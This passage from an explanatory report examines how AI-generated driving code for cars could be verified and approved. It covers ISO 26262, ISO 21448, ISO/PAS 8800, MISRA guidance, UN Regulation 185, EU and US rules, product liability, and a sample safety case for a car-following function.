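The practical option is to make the later checks strong enough for TD1. The checking tools, such as static analysers and solvers, then need their own classification because they can miss errors. Engineers know how to qualify these tools because they are conventional programs with fixed versions and precise requirements.

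### When the coder knows the check

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that Amazon Web Services built with the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, with separate tools for generating, editing and verifying C and C++ functions. The agent can run the verification tool, but developers can also run it at any time, on any code, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". In a two-week pilot, nine developers used verification more than the other two tools, including on code they had written themselves.

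The assistant also supports traceability, the link from each piece of code to the requirement it fulfils. Comments in AUMOVIO's code cite requirement numbers. When the assistant finds one, it looks up the full text of the requirement and adds it to the model's prompt. In a driving loop, the same method could link the 50-metre limit to the requirement behind it.

Zinovyeva and colleagues scored 822 functions with pattern-matching programs that look for violations of coding and architecture rules. Generated C code scored better than production code by AUMOVIO's engineers, but the researchers attribute this to what the checkers measure and don't consider the generated code better. The model had received the same rules in its prompt, and the checkers can't follow data through a program. Such a check shouldn't count as TD1 for anything beyond the patterns it matches.

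An assessor could easily confuse two meanings of "safe state". In Kirchner and Knoll's pipeline for adaptive cruise control, a software version reaches a "Safe State" once it passes the static checks and the simulation. In ISO 26262, a safe state is a vehicle condition that poses no unreasonable risk, such as being stopped off the road.

Even formal proofs cover only part of what an assessor needs. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), the paper on AI-written Java controllers for robots, describes its proofs as evidence towards certification and lists other requirements, including records of the development process, qualified tools, validated requirements and an independent review.

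### Hazards without a fault, and AI inside the car

A car can also cause a crash when every part works as its designers intended. ISO 21448, whose current edition dates from 2022, covers these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". They come from limits in a specification or a sensor, and from foreseeable misuse. If the requirement is to slow at 50 metres and the coder writes 25, the fault falls under ISO 26262. If the specification itself says 25 metres and the code follows it, the problem falls mainly under ISO 21448. This roughly matches ADRD's distinction between faults in the code and faults in the tactics.

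ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. A revision loop helps find hazardous scenarios and make them safe, since each collision report adds one to the known group. But it can't find events the simulator leaves out, so the company also needs data from real roads.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with artificial intelligence in vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it covers AI elements within the car, mainly machine learning, and gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. The type of software in the car therefore matters more than how the company wrote it:

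- A language model that chooses each action while the car drives, as in DiLu, is an AI element, so ISO/PAS 8800 applies.
- A neural network that recognises vehicles and fills in the table of positions is also an AI element.
- A function made of if-statements is ordinary software under ISO 26262, even if a language model wrote every line. The model is a development tool.

A company can use two further documents to combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product should address, but leaves the design and test methods to the company. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. Simkin (2021) described the scope of an early draft as Levels 3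 and 4. At Level 3 the car drives itself but may prompt a person to take over, and at Level 4 it needs no person within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which it has approval.

### MISRA's position on generated code

The MISRA consortium has long allowed some exceptions for machine-written code, and it publishes "permits" that make compliance easier in such cases. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* reports that the 2025 edition moves this guidance to a separate document, for code that no human reads or modifies. Rules to prevent confusing the letter O with a zero, for example, don't matter for such code.

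A language model doesn't fit MISRA's definition of an automatic code generator. MISRA (2025) defines one as a tool that translates a model, meaning an executable diagram in a modelling language, into a target language, much as a compiler translates a program. The diagram already determines what the code must do, whereas a driving tactic such as "slow down when the car ahead is too close" leaves the language model to choose a number for "too close".

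MISRA holds language-model code to the same standard as human-written code, including static analysis, peer review and unit tests, according to *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (Rozenau, 2025). Rozenau writes for Parasoft, which sells checking software and benefits from strict rules, but the account is consistent with MISRA's definition. Builders who argue that generated code is safer because people can read it would not need exceptions to that standard.

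### The UN regulation and EU type approval

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe voted for the first international regulation on fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. The manufacturer also needs a safety case, a safety management system covering how the company works, credible tests, and monitoring after release. The car must record data about its automated driving.

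According to the same report, the regulation would enter into force within about a month, but this was too early. In its official notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the text, Regulation 185. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

The rules contain few fixed pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) describes a parallel global text as a "safety assurance" approach that doesn't rely on explicit performance metrics. The rules don't specify a permitted number of simulated crashes, so a company has to propose a criterion and defend it.

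A company can use simulation as part of its evidence if it shows that the simulation is credible. The UN's assessment method examines five properties: what the simulator can represent, how accurately it reproduces measurements, whether its software is correct, whether its users have the right skills, and whether it suits the claim. The simulator highway-env ignores tyre grip, so it can't represent what a claim about wet roads would require. To show accuracy, the builder would have to supply measurements from a real car, which ADRD's published results don't include.

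Regulators haven't agreed how far to trust simulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins are unsettled in talks about letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other UN regulations.

Regulation 185 doesn't cover systems that only assist a driver. A separate UNECE regulation covers driver control assistance and has its own annex on the credibility of simulations. Drivers using these systems remain responsible for the vehicle at all times.

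The EU already regulates fully automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426, which requires a safety management system, criteria for judging simulation results, and reports of data from cars in use. UN regulations can enter EU law as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025), so UN Regulation 185 may later offer manufacturers a second route to approval.

Updates need care under both systems. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, guidance adopted by UNECE (2024), recommends validating AI systems before deployment and avoiding AI-related updates that significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. For a revision loop, this means freezing the approved version. The loop can keep revising code in the laboratory, but the company has to assess whether each new version needs approval before it goes into cars.

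### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve vehicles before sale, and the standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection rather than driving decisions. A vehicle could meet all of them even if its car-following rule slows it too late. If the rule proves to be a safety defect, NHTSA can order a recall, and a repair delivered as an over-the-air software update still counts as one.

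States control access to their roads. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Other states require much less.

The draft UN regulation could eventually influence US federal rules. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requested comments on the draft, including on possible conflicts with American standards. A UN vote doesn't change American law by itself. The United States would have to adopt some or all of the text through its own procedure, or notify the UN that it can't.

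The three systems compare as follows:

| | UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | EU rules for fully automated vehicles | US federal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The maker must show that virtual tests are credible | The authority assesses results from simulation | No approval of simulation evidence before self-certification |
| Safety management | The maker must have a system for it | The maker must have a system for it | Not part of self-certification |
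| Updates | Changes to approved functions may need new approval | Changes to approved functions may need new approval | No approval in advance, but recall rules apply to defects |
| Incidents | Monitoring and reporting after release | Reports of data from cars in use | Crash reports to NHTSA |

The American crash reports cover both automated driving systems and Level 2 assistance, in which the car steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) proposes that the agency continue collecting them, with changes.

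None of these systems seems to have a separate test for driving code written by a language model. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), a University of Warwick expert calls the UN approach "technology neutral", which leaves the approval authority to judge unusual methods within the safety case. The British transport ministry's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) noted that several UN regulations require a functional safety assessment, but that the UN had no framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system. That gap mainly concerns AI running in the car, and the authority can apply the ordinary rules for software and tools to AI-written code.

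### Who answers for a defect

Approval doesn't settle who pays after a crash. The EU's revised product liability directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers products placed on the market on or before that date. Under both, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not negligence. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product.

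For generated driving code, responsibility would probably fall as follows:

- **The carmaker** answers for a defective car, including its software and any updates under the carmaker's control. It can't avoid this by pointing out that a language model wrote the code.
- **A supplier** that provides the driving function also answers if its component is defective and makes the car defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company.
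- **The provider of the language model** is harder to reach. If the model only wrote code in an office, it isn't a component of the car, so the carmaker would more likely have to rely on its contract with the provider. If the model runs in the car, the provider may count as the manufacturer of a component.
- **An operator**, such as a robotaxi company, answers mainly under national traffic and negligence law. If it substantially modifies the car outside the maker's control, for example by installing its own driving code, the directive treats it as a manufacturer.

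Courts will have to test these boundaries, especially for the model's provider. Criminal liability is a separate matter, which Altunyaldiz (2020) raised for the Council of Europe in *Legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles*. It usually depends on what a particular person did or failed to do, such as approving a version despite a known crash.

The new directive also makes the loop's records more important. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, which could include prompts, rejected versions and collision reports, and may presume that the product is defective if the company refuses. The company could argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be weak for the 25-metre rule, because a solver could have found the fault before release.

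In the United States, injured people sue mainly under state law, which differs between states. A recall doesn't replace those claims.

### Should it matter who wrote the code?

In *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), the industry associations for suppliers (CLEPA) and carmakers (OICA) considered existing UN vehicle regulations still effective when companies use AI to create software or automate testing. In the discussion of the paper, Canada's expert also preferred technology-neutral requirements, and France's welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. A car that brakes too late is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI wrote its braking code, and special rules for AI-written code would be hard to apply once a person has edited half the lines.

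*LLMs in Coding and their Impact on the Commercial Software Engineering Landscape* (2025) takes the opposite view and advocates marking and checking every line that an AI wrote. It cites security tests in which about 42% of AI-generated snippets contained a known type of weakness. Without a figure for human programmers on the same tasks, this result supports checking all code carefully but does not yet justify treating AI-written code differently.

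The disagreement depends on whether the evidence can be the same. Suppose two identical functions pass the same 20 scenarios. An engineer derived the first from a braking formula before running any of them. A loop produced the second by revising it on those scenarios and keeping the best of 40 versions. The second result is much weaker evidence. A formal proof would remove this difference, because its validity doesn't depend on how anyone wrote the code.

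The safety target should therefore be the same for both authors, but the company should have to disclose how it produced and selected the code. An assessor needs that history to interpret the test results and to check whether one language model wrote the specification, the code and the tests. If one did, a single misunderstanding could affect all three.

### A sample safety case for car following

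Suppose a company wants approval for a function that controls the car's distance from the vehicle ahead. It works in one lane of a dry motorway, between 60 and 110 kilometres an hour. It never changes lane, the driver watches the road, and a separate monitor can brake. The main claim is that the function creates no unreasonable risk under these conditions. It depends on the narrower claims below:

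| Claim | Main evidence | Can the loop's simulation records support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hazard list is complete and the ratings are right | Hazard analysis with independent review | Partly: crashes can reveal missing hazards |
| 2. The required distance is right for real traffic | Traffic data, brake measurements, expert review | No |
| 3. The function keeps that distance for every permitted input | Formal proof with stated assumptions | No: a crash can disprove the claim, but clean runs can't prove it |
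| 4. The frozen version rarely crashes in simulated motorway traffic | Held-out scenarios, with a confidence bound | Yes, for the traffic in the simulator |
| 5. The last revision broke nothing in the regression set | Both versions run on every stored scenario | Yes |
| 6. The simulator predicts the real car's behaviour well enough | The same scenarios on a test track | No: the records supply only half of the comparison |
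| 7. The function copes with sensor errors | Measured errors, then tests with errors of that size | Partly: only if the builder added realistic errors |
| 8. The C++ version matches the tested one and always answers in time | Comparison of outputs, longest running time on the car's computer | Partly: recorded inputs can serve as test cases |
| 9. The monitor prevents a collision when the function is wrong | Proof, deliberate faults, analysis of shared hardware | Partly: simulated takeovers are useful examples |
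| 10. The car switches the function off safely outside its permitted conditions | Tests with rain, low speed and an inattentive driver | No, unless the simulator includes all three |
| 11. The development tools can't hide a dangerous error | Tool classification and qualification | No |
| 12. The company will find and correct faults after release | Safety management, incident reports, update procedure | No |

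Only claims 4 and 5 can rest mainly on the loop's own records, and both need precise wording. If the frozen version completes 2,995 independent held-out runs without a crash, claim 4 can be that the crash rate is below 0.1% per run, with 95% confidence. The wording should include the simulator, its traffic model and the software version. If claim 6 fails because the real car needs 20 metres more than the simulated one to slow down, claim 4 is still true, but it no longer supports the main claim.

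Each entry also needs an owner and a list of changes that would invalidate it. For instance, gentler brake settings would mean rechecking claims 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, even if the driving code had not changed.
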